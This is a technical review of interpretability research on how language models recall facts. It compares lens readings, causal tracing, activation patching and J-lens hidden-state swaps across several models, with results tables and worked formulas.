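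Earlier evidence on DoLa is mixed. Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025), in *Steering off Course*, tested it on ten models with TruthfulQA. On the same accuracy measure, it helped two models, left five unchanged and made three worse. Gao's rule fits the gain in Pythia-6.9B but not the slight drop in Qwen 2 7B, which is closely related to Gao's Qwen model. With six worked examples in the prompt and no intervention, their Mistral 7B scored 32%, higher than Gao's Mistral reached with CAA. This is another sign that the low baselines reflect the question format as well as missing knowledge.

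Da Silva and colleagues also plotted the probabilities of correct and incorrect TruthfulQA answers across the layers and found that both start to spike at the same layer. If so, that layer is where the model begins to promote answers of any kind, and we can't use it to tell whether the model is recalling a fact or producing a falsehood.

### Short answers that the model gets right

*How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* avoids most of these problems. It used MQuAKE, a set of facts with short answers, and kept only the prompts that each model answered correctly. It then used the tuned lens to find the layer at which the model's actual output token first crossed a rank threshold, and repeated this for a range of thresholds. One-token answers crossed at about layer 15 in Pythia-6.9B and layer 20 in Llama3-8B, both of which have 32 layers. The first token of a longer answer crossed at about layer 25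 in both models, while articles and prepositions crossed by about layer 5. Recording the last crossing instead of the first gave a similar pattern.

The contrast with MechLens is clearest in Pythia-6.9B, which both studies tested. The tuned lens can show an answer before the cell contains it, so layer 15 may be somewhat too early. But the lens alone is unlikely to explain the difference, because Gao's overall share changed little between lenses. The more likely causes are the length of the answers and the decision to keep only correct ones.

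In *Memory vs. Context?*, Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) gave 31 models prompts that stated a false capital, such as London for Poland, and then asked for that country's capital. Without the false statement, models with at least 1.4 billion parameters recalled 85% or more of the capitals, so most of these facts were stored in those models. They used the logit lens at the final token to compare the probabilities of the true and false capitals. In every model family, the two probabilities separated clearly only in the second half of the layers. This shows where one city becomes clearly more probable than the other, but either city could have become readable earlier.

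### When a known fact comes out wrong

If a model recalls a fact correctly only some of the time, researchers can compare how it processes that fact when it succeeds and when it fails. Jiang, Qi and colleagues (2024) made this comparison in *On Large Language Models’ Hallucination with Regard to Known Facts*, using Llama2-7B-chat, a 32-layer model. In their leading example, the model completes "The capital of Canada is the city of" with "Ottawa", but completes "What is the capital of Canada? It is the city of" with "Toronto". They built more than 30,000 prompts by asking for each fact in several ways, then compared pairs in which one wording produced the right answer and another didn't.

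In successful runs, the correct answer typically became readable around layer 20. Jiang and colleagues then found the intermediate position at which the logit lens most often ranked each kind of token first. Averaged over the types of fact, the correct answer ranked first at its position in 78% of successful runs and 31% of failed ones. (In MechLens, no correct answer ranked first at any intermediate layer.) So in most failures the model seems not to have retrieved the answer at all. In some, though, a correct answer such as "Ottawa" would rise in the ranking as it does in a successful run, and later layers would lower it again.

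The wrong outputs, by contrast, were often present from the lowest layers under the tuned lens and persisted to the end, while under the logit lens they appeared only in the last two layers. Jiang and colleagues trained a simple classifier on these curves, and it detected wrong outputs with 88% accuracy. Part of that accuracy may come from the kinds of words in the outputs. In a sample of about 200 errors, only a little over half named a wrong entity, and the rest were expressions of uncertainty or irrelevant text. An output such as "not clear" starts with a common word, which would give it a different curve from the name of a city anyway.

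More recent work has also found individual cases of suppression. In an example from *TRACE* (2026), support for the correct birthplace, "Vestfold", is strongest in the earliest layers and gradually weakens, and the model finally outputs "Oslo". Readings from such early layers should be interpreted with caution.

### The right answer in another language

A fact can also be readable in a word that researchers aren't tracking. *Paths Not Taken* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested Llama-3.2-3B on 2,862 facts in six languages. When the model answered correctly in Japanese, the English answer began to climb the logit lens's rankings at around layer 10 and was on average the top word at layer 21. The Japanese answer overtook it only in the last few of the 28 layers. Anyone tracking only the Japanese word would have concluded that the fact became readable only in those last layers.

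The model answered 21% of its multilingual prompts correctly. In 22% of the failures, the correct English answer was readable at around layer 21, but the model didn't convert it into the language of the prompt. In the other 78%, neither the correct English answer nor its translation ranked first. Lu and colleagues repaired many of the first kind of failure by taking the average difference between hidden states on translation prompts and on factual prompts and adding it at layer 21. Among runs where the correct English answer appeared in the middle layers, the share with a correct final answer rose from 40% to 68%.

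*Lost in Multilinguality* (Wang, Adel and colleagues, 2025) reports much the same in LLaMA2-7B. The correct answer rose in rank in both English and the prompt's language from layer 12, and the two diverged at layer 28, when the English version began to fall. When the model was asked in Chinese for the capital of Canada, its middle layers decoded to the English "Ottawa", but it then output the Chinese for "Toronto". In the much smaller BLOOM-560M, the middle layers decoded to a mixture of European languages, so the intermediate language isn't always English.

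Wang and colleagues also give a good reason not to score answers by their first token. Asked in Chinese which continent Vinson Massif is on, BLOOM answered "South America" instead of the correct "Antarctica". The two names begin with the same token in Chinese, so a lens study that tracked only that token would have recorded a correct answer becoming readable.

### What the readable layer establishes

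For short facts that a model gets right, the answer usually becomes readable at the final token well before the last layer. On the averages above, this happens 47% of the way up Pythia-6.9B, 63% in Llama3-8B and about 63% in Llama2-7B-chat. In Llama-3.2-3B it happens at 75%, if the English word counts as the answer. MechLens doesn't overturn this, because it can't tell whether an answer becomes readable late or never. But it gives good reason to expect that the correct answer to a hard, open-ended question often can't be read from a model's middle layers.

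A cell may contain the answer in a form that the logit lens can't read. *How Transformers Reject Wrong Answers* (Marín, 2026) added a correct or an incorrect one-token answer to each of 300 questions and examined the cells at that token. Across six models, classifiers trained on the cells best distinguished correct from incorrect answers at between 21% and 52% of the model's depth. In the largest model, LLaMA-2 13B, the wrong token's advantage under the logit lens peaked at 85% of the depth. This suggests that a cell can contain information well before the layer at which the lens can read it. The comparison is imperfect, though, because the model was given the answer and didn't have to recall it, and Marín makes no causal claim.

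These layers also describe only one column of the grid, the final token. Jiang and colleagues looked only there because, in practice, lenses show little trace of the output at earlier tokens. On the three-stage account, the lookup happens in a different column, at "France". A crystallization layer of 20 at "is" therefore fits equally well with a lookup at layer 5 or layer 18.

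## Patching experiments: the layer at which the model depends on the fact

To distinguish a lookup at layer 5 from one at layer 18, researchers intervene in the column above "France" and check how the output changes. They usually use activation patching, which replaces a cell in one run with the same cell from a run on another prompt.

Suppose a model has processed both "The capital of France is" and "The capital of Japan is". A researcher reruns the Japan prompt but, after layer 10, overwrites the cell at "Japan" with the cell at "France" from the other run. The layers above then run as normal. If the model outputs "Paris", that one cell was enough to change the answer. If it still outputs "Tokyo", the information needed for the answer had probably already moved from "Japan" to later tokens at a lower layer.

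The direction of the copy determines what the experiment tests. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024), a guide to the method, uses "denoising" for copying a cell from the run with the right answer into the other run, which tests whether the cell is sufficient for the answer. It uses "noising" for copying a cell in the opposite direction, which tests whether the original cell was necessary.

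The two tests can give different results. If two cells each carry enough information to produce "Paris", copying either one into the Japan run will produce "Paris", but damaging only one of them in the France run will not change the answer, because the other still works. A researcher who ran only the damage test would wrongly conclude that neither cell mattered.

### Causal tracing, step by step

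Meng, Bau and colleagues introduced the best-known version of the method, causal tracing, in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022). It is a form of denoising that uses random noise instead of a second country, and it takes three runs:

1. In the clean run, the model reads "The Space Needle is in downtown" and gives "Seattle" some probability. The researcher saves every cell.
2. In the corrupted run, the researcher adds random noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens before the first layer. The probability of "Seattle" falls.
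3. In the restored run, the noise stays in place, but the researcher puts back one saved cell. The model recomputes everything that depends on it.

Two differences summarise the result:

total effect = P(clean) − P(corrupted)

indirect effect = P(restored) − P(corrupted)

If the three probabilities were 90%, 10% and 60%, the total effect would be 80 percentage points and the indirect effect of the restored cell would be 50. Repeating the third run for every cell gives a map of indirect effects across the grid, and averaging the maps over many facts gives each cell's average indirect effect. The noise leaves the words for the relation intact, so the map shows only where the model depends on information about the subject.

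### The two sites in GPT-2 XL

Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL, a 48-layer model from 2019, completed correctly. The probability of the right answer averaged 27.0% without the noise and 8.47% with it. Two regions of the grid stood out.

The late site, at the final token in the last layers, was expected because restoring the last cell restores the output by definition. The new finding was the early site, at the last token of the subject in the middle layers. The average effect of restoring it peaked at layer 15, counting from zero. The main text reports a peak of 8.7 percentage points, but the appendix gives a restored probability of 15.0%, which implies about 6.5. By either figure, restoring a single cell recovered between a third and a half of the probability lost to the noise.

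The best layer also varied from fact to fact. When Meng and colleagues picked the most effective layer at the subject token separately for each prompt, the restored probability averaged 19.5%. Layer 15 is therefore the best layer on average, but it may not be the best for a particular fact.

They then tried to separate the contributions of MLP blocks and attention. Restoring the output of a single block had almost no effect, so they restored ten neighbouring layers at a time. At the subject token, restoring MLP outputs had an effect of up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention outputs. At the final token, attention mattered more, and its effect peaked around layer 32.

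A further test restored a clean cell at the subject token while holding the MLP outputs there at their corrupted values. Cells in the lowest layers lost their effect, but cells higher up kept most of theirs. Holding the attention outputs at their corrupted values instead did not cause this loss. So restoring a low-layer cell at the subject helps only if the MLP blocks above can process it, and by the higher layers that processing is largely complete.

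The effect of restoring the subject token can peak at a layer even if the fact isn't stored there. In the lowest layers, information about the rest of the name hasn't yet reached the last token of "Space Needle", and the noise has damaged the tokens it must come from. In the upper layers, restoring the subject's cell comes too late because the handoff has passed, and later tokens already carry what they need from the subject. The peak falls between these layers, and its exact position depends on both where the last token receives the rest of the name and where the handoff occurs.

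The amount and type of corruption also affect the results. Meng and colleagues used noise three times the normal spread of the embeddings, and found that noise equal to the spread had too little effect to measure. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) found that changing the corruption method or the measure could change the conclusions. It also gives tentative evidence that some corruption methods make models behave abnormally, and recommends replacing the subject with another real one instead of adding noise.

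### The peak in newer models

Researchers have since found the early site in many models, but its depth varies. In *Moir*, Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2026) traced three newer models, each before and after instruction tuning, to decide which layers to edit. They divided each indirect effect by the total effect, so a score of 1 means full recovery.

| Model | Layers | Usable prompts (of 100) | Peak layer | Score at peak |
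|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, base | 32 | 62 | 4 | 0.28 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, instruct | 32 | 58 | 4 | 0.34 |
| OLMo2-7B, base | 32 | 52 | 11 | 0.34 |
| OLMo2-7B, instruct | 32 | 51 | 12 | 0.31 |
| Qwen3-8B, base | 36 | 48 | 8 | 0.83 |
| Qwen3-8B, instruct | 36 | 41 | 14 | 1.12 |

Llama and OLMo2 have the same number of layers, but their peaks are seven or eight layers apart. An edit to one model at a layer chosen for the other could easily miss the peak.

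Some of these peaks are barely higher than the scores at nearby layers. In the base Llama model, layer 4 scores 0.283 and layer 3 scores 0.282, and even layer 0 reaches 0.199. In the base OLMo2 model, every layer from 8 to 14 scores between 0.29 and 0.34. With only 50 or 60 usable prompts per model, the order of neighbouring layers could easily change in another sample.

Qwen's apparent shift from layer 8 to layer 14 also looks smaller in the full figures. Layer 8 scores about the same before and after instruction tuning (0.83 and 0.81), while layer 14 rises from 0.70 to 1.11. The base model already had a strong effect at layer 14, and tuning seems to have strengthened it without removing the effect at layer 8. The usable prompts may also differ between the two versions, which could account for part of the change.

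Kwon and colleagues take Qwen's high scores as a sign that it stores facts in a small range of layers. But a score above 1 is odd, because it means that restoring one cell made the answer more likely than it was in the undisturbed run. Small denominators may partly explain this, since they kept any prompt on which the noise lowered the answer's probability by more than one percentage point. If the probability fell from 3% to 1% and then rose to 5% on restoration, the score would be 2.

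Two other studies found the early site in further models. *Circuit-Diff* (2026) reproduced causal tracing on Gemma-2-2B and found that the effects of blocking MLP outputs and blocking attention outputs differed most in layers 3 to 10. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) found both sites in all four models it traced, including Dream, a diffusion model that fills in masked words instead of writing strictly from left to right. The early site depended mainly on MLP blocks, although early attention made a smaller contribution in Qwen and in Dream, whose developers started from Qwen's weights.

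### Attention or MLP blocks?

Researchers still disagree about how much attention contributes at the subject token. Meng and colleagues noticed that attention mattered more there in GPT-J and GPT-NeoX than in GPT-2 XL, and suggested that models with fewer layers have to gather the subject's name more quickly. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* examined 17 models with three tests, which gave conflicting results for Qwen.

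The first test restored attention or MLP outputs, much as Meng and colleagues had done. Early MLP blocks had the larger effect in GPT-2 XL and LLaMA-3.2-1B, while early attention had the larger effect in Qwen-2.5-1.5B and a DeepSeek model built on it. The second test restored the subject's cell but blocked either attention or the MLP at the layer where that component's effect was most concentrated. The table shows how much of the restored cell's effect disappeared.

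| Model | Blocking attention | Blocking the MLP |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 31% | 70% |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 11% | 89% |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 8% | 84% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 0% | 84% |

On the second test, Qwen depends on MLP blocks as heavily as the other models do. The third test set the outputs of attention or MLP blocks to zero over five layers and counted how many of the model's top 50 words were still related to the subject. Blocking early attention in Qwen reduced this number sharply. The researchers trust this result over the second test because, they argue, information can get around a blocked attention layer by other routes. They conclude that Qwen stores many of its facts in early attention.

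Early attention may mostly supply the subject's identity, which MLP blocks then use to look up the facts. This would also reconcile the three results. Restoring attention's clean output would put the identity back into a noisy run, and zeroing that output would leave the MLP blocks with an incomplete name. Blocking attention after restoring the whole cell would do little, because the cell already contains the identity. If so, the first and third tests show that Qwen needs early attention to recall a fact, but not that attention stores it.

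The study checked whether long names were responsible, and Qwen's early attention still had a strong effect when the subject was a single token. This counts against the idea that attention only joins the pieces of a name. It doesn't rule out the broader explanation, because a token can attend to itself, so attention's output can carry the token's identity.

The pattern also doesn't follow model families consistently. GPT-2 Large also showed a strong early attention effect, and LLaMA-3.2-3B depended on early attention in the third test although LLaMA-3.1-8B didn't. The differences weren't explained by MLP width, number of attention heads, attention type or vocabulary size.

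### Locking the subject and finding a path

Causal tracing measures how much one cell can repair the model's output, but not how many layers must process the subject before the fact becomes available. Hochman and colleagues used two operations to address that question.

The first experiment, *lock*, copies the subject's cells from one layer into every layer above it. The earliest sufficient layer is the lowest one that can be copied this way while the model still gives the right answer. It was usually early, but for some facts it was as high as layer 15 or 20.

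The second test, *isolate*, used a prompt about Angela Merkel's mother tongue. They substituted Bill Gates for Merkel at all but a few chosen layers. If the chosen layers are 4 and 8, Merkel's original embedding goes straight into layer 4, and the output of layer 4 goes straight into layer 8. At the skipped layers, later tokens attend to Gates's cells instead of Merkel's.

To find a path, Hochman and colleagues start at the embedding and skip as many layers as they can without losing the answer. In their example, locking works from layer 9. Jumping to layer 5 produces "English", the answer for Gates, but jumping to layer 4 preserves "German". The search then restarts from layer 4 and can jump to layer 8. They call the result a minimal path, meaning that removing any of its layers would lose the answer, though it may not be the shortest path.

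For the alternative paths, they ran the same search without requiring it to finish by the earliest sufficient layer.

| Average over 2,000 facts per model | LLaMA 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Earliest sufficient layer | 4.61 | 7.97 |
| Length of main path, counting the embedding | 5.91 | 7.97 |
| Layers skipped on main path | 0.7 | 2.0 |
| Facts with a different alternative path | 80.1% | 82.7% |
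| Layer where alternative path ends | 13.93 | 18.06 |
| Length of alternative path | 9.47 | 10.47 |

The evidence for skipping is much stronger in Qwen than in LLaMA. Two-thirds of LLaMA's main paths skip nothing, so for most facts LLaMA needs every layer up to the point where the subject is ready.

The alternative paths suggest considerable redundancy. In about a third of prompts, the model still answered correctly when Hochman and colleagues joined the start of the main path to the end of the alternative one. Their search tries only one sequence of jumps, so it probably misses other working paths.

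However, the depth of the alternative paths depends partly on the method. When the skipped layers received a copy of Merkel's own earlier representation instead of Gates's cells, LLaMA's main paths hardly changed, but its alternative paths ended at layer 17.7 on average instead of 13.9. Hochman and colleagues suggest that the conflicting information about Gates had made the model finish earlier.

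In another test, replacing the subject's representation with the other person's, from the layer where it is ready upward, destroyed the answer in more than 99% of cases in both models. So at layer 4 or 5, LLaMA's later tokens still need information from the subject, which they must get at later layers.

Hochman and colleagues gave the finished representation to every layer and left no trace of the other person, but that representation often wasn't enough by itself. LLaMA no longer produced the answer 37% of the time, and Qwen 63%. About 15% of paths needed correct information to leave the subject at layer 0, before the model could plausibly have worked out the answer. That early information may be about who or what the subject is, but the experiment doesn't identify its content.

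### Llama's causal peak and its readable answer

The results for Llama-3.1-8B agree fairly well. Kwon and colleagues' causal peak is at layer 4, and Hochman and colleagues' earliest sufficient layer averages 4.6. For Qwen3-8B, the earliest sufficient layer is 8, which matches the base model's peak but is well before the instruct model's peak at layer 14. These results are compatible because the subject's representation can be sufficient at layer 8 and still have its largest measured effect several layers later.

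The correct answer becomes readable through the logit lens much later than the causal peak. In Gao's measurements on Llama-3.1-8B, it entered the lens's top ten at layer 29.4 of 32 on average. Without the 71% of answers that Gao's rule assigns to the last layer, the mean is about layer 23, still far above the causal peak.

The gap is suggestive at most, because the two measurements differ in almost every way. Kwon and colleagues used short factual completions and measured the effect of restoring a cell at the subject token. Gao used TruthfulQA questions, many of which the model got wrong, and looked for the answer at the end of the prompt. The three-stage account would predict a gap in this direction anyway, since enrichment comes before extraction. A fair comparison would apply both tests to the same facts in the same cells.

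### What a whole cell leaves open

A cell in Llama-3.1-8B contains 4,096 numbers, and patching replaces all of them at once. If patching a cell makes the model answer "Paris", something in the new numbers was enough to produce that answer. It could have been "Paris" itself, the identity of France, or a mixture of facts about the country from which later layers extracted the capital.

Meng and colleagues' test with the MLP outputs narrows this down a little. If the effect of restoring a cell depends on the MLP blocks above it, the cell probably contains material for a lookup that hasn't finished. If the effect no longer depends on them, the lookup at the subject is probably complete. Even then, the cell may not contain the answer in a form that resembles the word "Paris", because attention can transform the information it moves to the final token.

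Locking has the same limitation. It shows that the subject needs no more processing, but the model could still copy the identity of France to later tokens and look up the capital there.

Hochman and colleagues tried to detect the subject's identity directly with Patchscopes, a method that copies a cell into a different prompt and has the model describe it. The method recovered a full multi-token name from at least one step on only 12.9% of LLaMA's main paths and 9.1% of Qwen's. A model can therefore use a subject's cell to recall a fact even when Patchscopes can't recover the subject's name from it.

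If a patch from Japan produces "yen" for the currency question as well as "Tokyo" for the capital, the cell must carry more than the word "Tokyo". It could still carry either Japan's identity or a collection of facts about Japan. Telling these apart requires an edit that changes only one component of the cell.

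## Swap experiments: changing the capital by editing a hidden state

A swap removes the direction for "France" from a cell, adds the direction for "Japan", and leaves the rest of the cell unchanged. The most direct results on such swaps date from 2026, but two studies tried related edits in 2023.

### Two forerunners

Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic*, applied the logit lens at the final token as GPT-2 Medium, a 24-layer model, answered a question about the capital of Poland. The top word was "Poland" from layers 15 to 18 and "Warsaw" from layer 19 on. The MLP block at layer 19 caused the change, so they saved the vector that the block had added and reused it elsewhere.

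The researchers gave the model a meaningless pattern, "table mug free China table mug free China table mug free", which it would normally continue with "China". When they replaced the MLP outputs in layers 18 to 23 with the saved vector, "Beijing" became the top prediction instead. The same vector had turned "Poland" into "Warsaw", so it can't represent a particular city. It works more like an instruction to replace the country in the hidden state with its capital.

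The method was unreliable, though. On world capitals, the right city was the model's top prediction only 21.3% of the time, and in about 37% of cases the edit had no real effect. Merullo and colleagues suspect that the model had only weak associations for many less common countries. The effect on capitals was weaker in the larger GPT-J.

Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, edited the subject token instead. They asked whether, for a given relation, everything the model does between the subject's cell and the answer could be approximated by one linear map:

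output = βW s + b

Here s is the subject's cell at a chosen layer, and the formula's output approximates the last cell at the final token. The matrix W is a Jacobian averaged over eight examples of the relation. The J-lens uses the same kind of matrix, but averages it over unrelated text. The multiplier β corrects for W's underestimate of how much the model's output changes. Going from one country's cell to another's changed the model's output about 4.2 times as much as W predicted.

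They scored each map separately for reading and for editing. The reading score, which they call faithfulness, is how often the map gives the same word as the full model for a new subject. The editing score, causality, is how often an edit derived from the map makes the model give the intended new answer. To change France's capital to Tokyo, they take the difference between the output vectors for the two cities and run it backwards through the map:

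Δs = W†(o′ − o)

The edit then adds Δs to France's cell. W† is an approximate inverse of W that keeps only its strongest directions, because noise in the weak ones would otherwise dominate the edit.

On prompts such as "The capital of France is", GPT-J's map scored 84% for reading and 94% for editing. The sample was only 24 countries, eight of which were used to fit the map. Editing also beat reading for nearly all of the 47 relations tested. Reading has to pick the right word from the whole vocabulary using the map alone, whereas an edit only has to move the hidden state in roughly the right direction, and the model's later layers then produce the answer. The layer for each relation was also chosen to give the best edits, which favours the editing score.

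Capitals are an unusually easy case. For the chief executives of companies, no linear method matched the model more than 6% of the time. Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, found a similar spread in a newer model, OLMo-3-7B, where the maps matched the model 87.5% of the time for capitals and 7.5% for the name of a person's father. They could predict much of this spread without using the relation. A lens fitted only on prompts like "France is known for" tended to rank the answer higher for relations where the maps matched the model more often (a rank correlation of 0.74). The results on capitals may therefore not generalize to facts that a model doesn't strongly associate with their subject.

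Hernandez and colleagues' edit also uses a map for one relation. It can make the model name Tokyo as the capital of France, but the score doesn't measure whether the model would also name the yen as France's currency. A swap instead uses a direction for the country itself.

### Push and swap

Zahedi and colleagues ran their experiment on the 34-layer Gemma-3-4B-it. Each prompt listed five countries with their capitals and then a sixth country, whose capital the model had to supply. They kept only items that the model answered correctly and whose words were single tokens. They then edited one cell at a time, at every layer, using either a push or a swap.

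A push moves the cell h towards a word w:

h′ = h + α‖h‖ d_w

The vector d_w is the word's direction, scaled to length one, and ‖h‖ is the length of the cell. In this experiment α was 1, so the push was as long as the cell, a very large edit.

A swap replaces an old word o with a new word n:

h′ = h − (h·d_o) d_o + s |h·d_o| d_n

The dot product h·d_o measures how much of the old word's direction the cell contains. The formula removes that amount and adds *s* times as much of the new word's direction. Suppose the cell is (3, 1, 5), the direction for "France" is (1, 0, 0) and the direction for "Japan" is (0, 1, 0). The dot product with "France" is 3. At strength *s* = 2, the value in the main experiment, the swap removes the 3 and adds 6 along "Japan", which gives (0, 7, 5) and leaves the last number unchanged.

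Both formulas need a direction for each word, and each lens supplies a different one. The logit lens scores a word by multiplying the cell by that word's row of the unembedding matrix, u_w, so its direction is simply u_w. The J-lens first multiplies the cell by the averaged Jacobian J_ℓ. Leaving out the normalisation, its score is

u_w · (J_ℓ h) = (J_ℓᵀ u_w) · h

where ᵀ means exchanging the matrix's rows and columns. The J-lens direction is therefore J_ℓᵀ u_w. As *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) explains, this is the steepest direction for steering towards the word, on average over contexts. The guarantee is only first-order, so it holds for small changes.

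In the rotation example, where the upper layers turn (0, 1) into (1, 0), the logit-lens direction for "Paris" is (1, 0) and the J-lens direction is (0, 1). Adding the J-lens direction to a middle-layer cell raises the final score for "Paris", while adding the logit-lens direction lowers the score for "London" and doesn't change the score for "Paris".

The two directions are also very different in Gemma. Their average cosine over 203 words was 0.06 at layer 8, which is nearly perpendicular, 0.31 at layer 20, and 0.79 at layer 33.

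### The results on Gemma

Zahedi and colleagues ran the same tests on four tasks. A push counts as working from the first layer where it makes the target word the top prediction for at least 90% of items. The last two columns show success at the best layer.

| Task | Logit-lens push works from | J-lens push works from | J-lens swap | Copying the whole cell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country to capital | Layer 7 | Layer 28 | 73% (layer 20) | 99% |
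| Product to company | Layer 6 | Layer 30 | 45% (layer 21) | 95% |
| Word to antonym | Layer 7 | Layer 22 | 0% | 80% |
| English to French | Layer 8 | Layer 27 | 1% (layer 20) | 88% |

The push edits the final token's hidden state to make the model output another country's capital, such as "Tokyo" after "France". Pushing along the logit-lens direction works even in early layers because the residual stream carries the added vector to the output almost unchanged. At the layers where the logit-lens push worked on every item, the J-lens push worked on at most 7% of items in any task.

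Zahedi and colleagues attribute the difference to what the directions represent. They see the J-lens direction as an input that the layers above usually turn into the word, and at the final token there is little processing left to do. This is plausible, but the way the J-lens averages may matter too. It counts effects on all later tokens, most of which come well after the cell in a long prompt, while at the final token only the effect on that same token counts. A Jacobian also describes the effect of small changes, and a push as long as the cell is a large one. Repeating the test with a Jacobian that covers only the current token would help separate these explanations.

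Each swap edited the hidden state at the country's token and counted as a success only if the model then gave the new country's capital. Swaps using the J-lens direction succeeded for 73% of 100 pairs at layer 20. Swaps using the logit-lens direction succeeded for 2% at that layer and at most 6% at any layer. Random edits of the same size as the J-lens swaps never succeeded. Choosing the best layer on half of the pairs and scoring on the other half changed the rates by at most five percentage points.

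The J-lens swap changed the cell by only 1–5% of its length. Such a small change, which doesn't include the word "Tokyo", produced that answer surprisingly often. Its small size may be one reason the swap succeeded less often than copying the whole cell, which worked for up to 99% of pairs. When a swap failed, the model usually kept its original answer instead of giving a wrong one, as we would expect if the edit was too weak.

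Errors in the direction probably also contribute. *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper* argues that they matter more for editing than for reading, because an edit can miss part of the concept and adds the error to the cell.

These results come from one prompt format and mainly from one model. In a pilot on the smaller Gemma-3-1B, which has 26 layers, the logit-lens push worked from layer 6 and the J-lens push from layer 21. The J-lens swap succeeded 90% of the time and the logit-lens swap 23%. The J-lens direction was therefore better for swaps in both models, though the logit-lens direction was not as useless in the smaller model as in the larger one.

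### The handoff

Every swap stopped working after layer 21 or 22. To find out why, Zahedi and colleagues took a prompt ending in "Russia" and replaced the hidden state at that word with the one from the same prompt ending in "Japan", one layer at a time. Replacements up to layer 21 made the model answer "Tokyo". From layer 22 on, the model answered "Moscow", even though the hidden state at "Russia" now held everything the model had computed for Japan.

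For this prompt, the information that determines the capital therefore moves from the country token to later tokens at layer 22. In 20 other pairs, copying the hidden states of the tokens after the country began to work better than copying the country's own hidden state at about the same layer. Above that depth, we can't expect an edit to the country's hidden state alone to work, however well its direction is chosen.

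Hernandez and colleagues found a similar limit in GPT-J. For several relations, their map could still recover the answer from the subject's cell at layers where edits had begun to fail. They suggest that information leaks from the subject's unedited cells at lower layers. An edit at one layer leaves those cells unchanged, and information from them may already have reached later tokens.

The depth of the best swap is hard to reconcile with a simple version of the three-stage account. If MLP blocks have already added "Paris" to France's cell by the middle layers, changing the country at layer 20 should be too late, because only a layer or two remain before the handoff. Yet the model still produces "Tokyo". The model may pass the country's identity to later tokens and look up the capital there, a possibility the locking experiments also left open. Merullo and colleagues saw something like this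 at the final token of GPT-2 Medium, where "Poland" appeared at an earlier layer than "Warsaw".

Another possibility is that the J-lens direction for "Japan" also includes some of the country's associations. Mentions of Tokyo often lead a model to say "Japan", so the representations of Japan and Tokyo could easily overlap. The country-capital experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

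### Antonyms and translations

The J-lens swap failed almost completely when the task was to give a word's antonym or its French translation. Copying the whole cell still worked for 80% and 88% of pairs, so the cell contained the necessary information, but the J-lens seems to have had the wrong direction for it.

The readings support this. At a country's own token, the J-lens ranked the country first or second from layer 1 on. In the antonym and translation tasks, it ranked words only about 200th at their own tokens at layer 4. When Zahedi and colleagues copied in a new cell at layer 12, the new country was, in 65% of pairs, among the five words that rose most in the J-lens readings. A new antonym-task word ranked about 1,100th by this measure, and a new translation-task word about 2,100th. Across pairs, the worse the J-lens ranked the old word, the less the swap resembled the effect of copying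 the cell (a rank correlation of −0.62).

They attribute this to averaging. "France" means much the same thing in most texts, so its effects remain after averaging over many contexts. A word like "flat", which has 24 senses in the dictionary database WordNet, has different effects in each sense. In both tasks, words with more senses ranked worse under the J-lens at layer 4, with correlations of 0.45 for antonyms and 0.71 for translations.

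A word with many senses may become readable only after the context has settled its meaning, which may leave few layers for an edit. Swapping "undue" for "rural" at strength 4 changed the answer from "due" to "urban", but only at layers 18 to 20. The J-lens showed formatting tokens in both cells at layer 12, and the handoff came at layer 21. "Comfortable" first entered the top five at layer 23, and a swap could not work at any layer.

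Before a swap, it may help to check whether the J-lens shows the old word at its own token. Passing this check doesn't guarantee success, since countries pass it from layer 1 but swaps between them work best around layer 20. The evidence that the check predicts failure is mostly correlational, and only one of 100 antonym pairs worked ("undue" to "rural").

### From France to China

If a swap changes the country, it should also change the answers to other questions about that country. Gurnee and colleagues tested this on Claude Sonnet 4.5 in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They made the same edit to the model's hidden state, replacing "France" with "China", for prompts about the country's capital, language and continent. The model answered with China's capital, language and continent.

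Their swap differs slightly from Zahedi and colleagues'. It expresses part of the cell as a mixture of the two words' J-lens directions and exchanges the two amounts. If a cell contains 3 units of "France" and 1 of "China", the swapped cell contains 1 of "France" and 3 of "China". In symbols,

h′ = h + V(σ(c) − c), with c = V⁺h

where V holds the two directions side by side, V⁺ is its pseudoinverse, which finds the two amounts c, and σ exchanges them. Solving for both amounts together avoids counting the same part of the cell twice when the directions overlap, as those for two countries probably do.

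They also applied the edit much more widely, at every token and across a band of middle layers. This makes it harder for the model to recover "France" from an unedited cell, so the handoff is less of an obstacle. However, a successful swap doesn't show which token or layer the model relied on.

In the full experiment, Gurnee and colleagues used countries, months, animals and number words, with four questions for each category and 12 swaps per question. The intended answer became the top prediction in 76 of 192 trials (40%), and in 101 (53%) when they doubled the amount subtracted and added. These figures aren't directly comparable with the 73% for capitals in Gemma, because they include categories that worked much less well than countries.

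Swaps worked better when the old word was more strongly present in the unedited cells. Gurnee and colleagues measured this presence as the cosine between those cells and the word's J-lens direction, averaged over the word's own tokens and the position where they read the answer. Countries scored highest and swapped most reliably, while number words scored lowest and swapped poorly. The failures on antonyms and translations fit this pattern. But countries and numbers differ in many other ways, and the model may do arithmetic on small numbers using parts of the cell that don't line up with any number word.

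### How specific is the swap?

*JLence*, a small independent reproduction run on a Mac, repeated the France-to-China swap on open models and added a question about currency. In Gemma-2-9b-it, "Paris" had a probability of 45% before the edit, and "Beijing" had a probability of 42% after it. The edit also changed the model's answers for language from French to Mandarin, for continent from Europe to Asia, and for currency from the euro to the renminbi.

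As a control, *JLence* also applied the same France-to-China edit to a prompt about Germany, where the answer should have stayed "Berlin". It did in the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, with "Beijing" at only about 0.5%. In the 1.5-billion-parameter version, the probability of "Berlin" fell from 48% to 0.8%. In Gemma-2-9b-it, the probability of "Beijing" rose to 72%. So in two of the three models, the edit wasn't specific to France.

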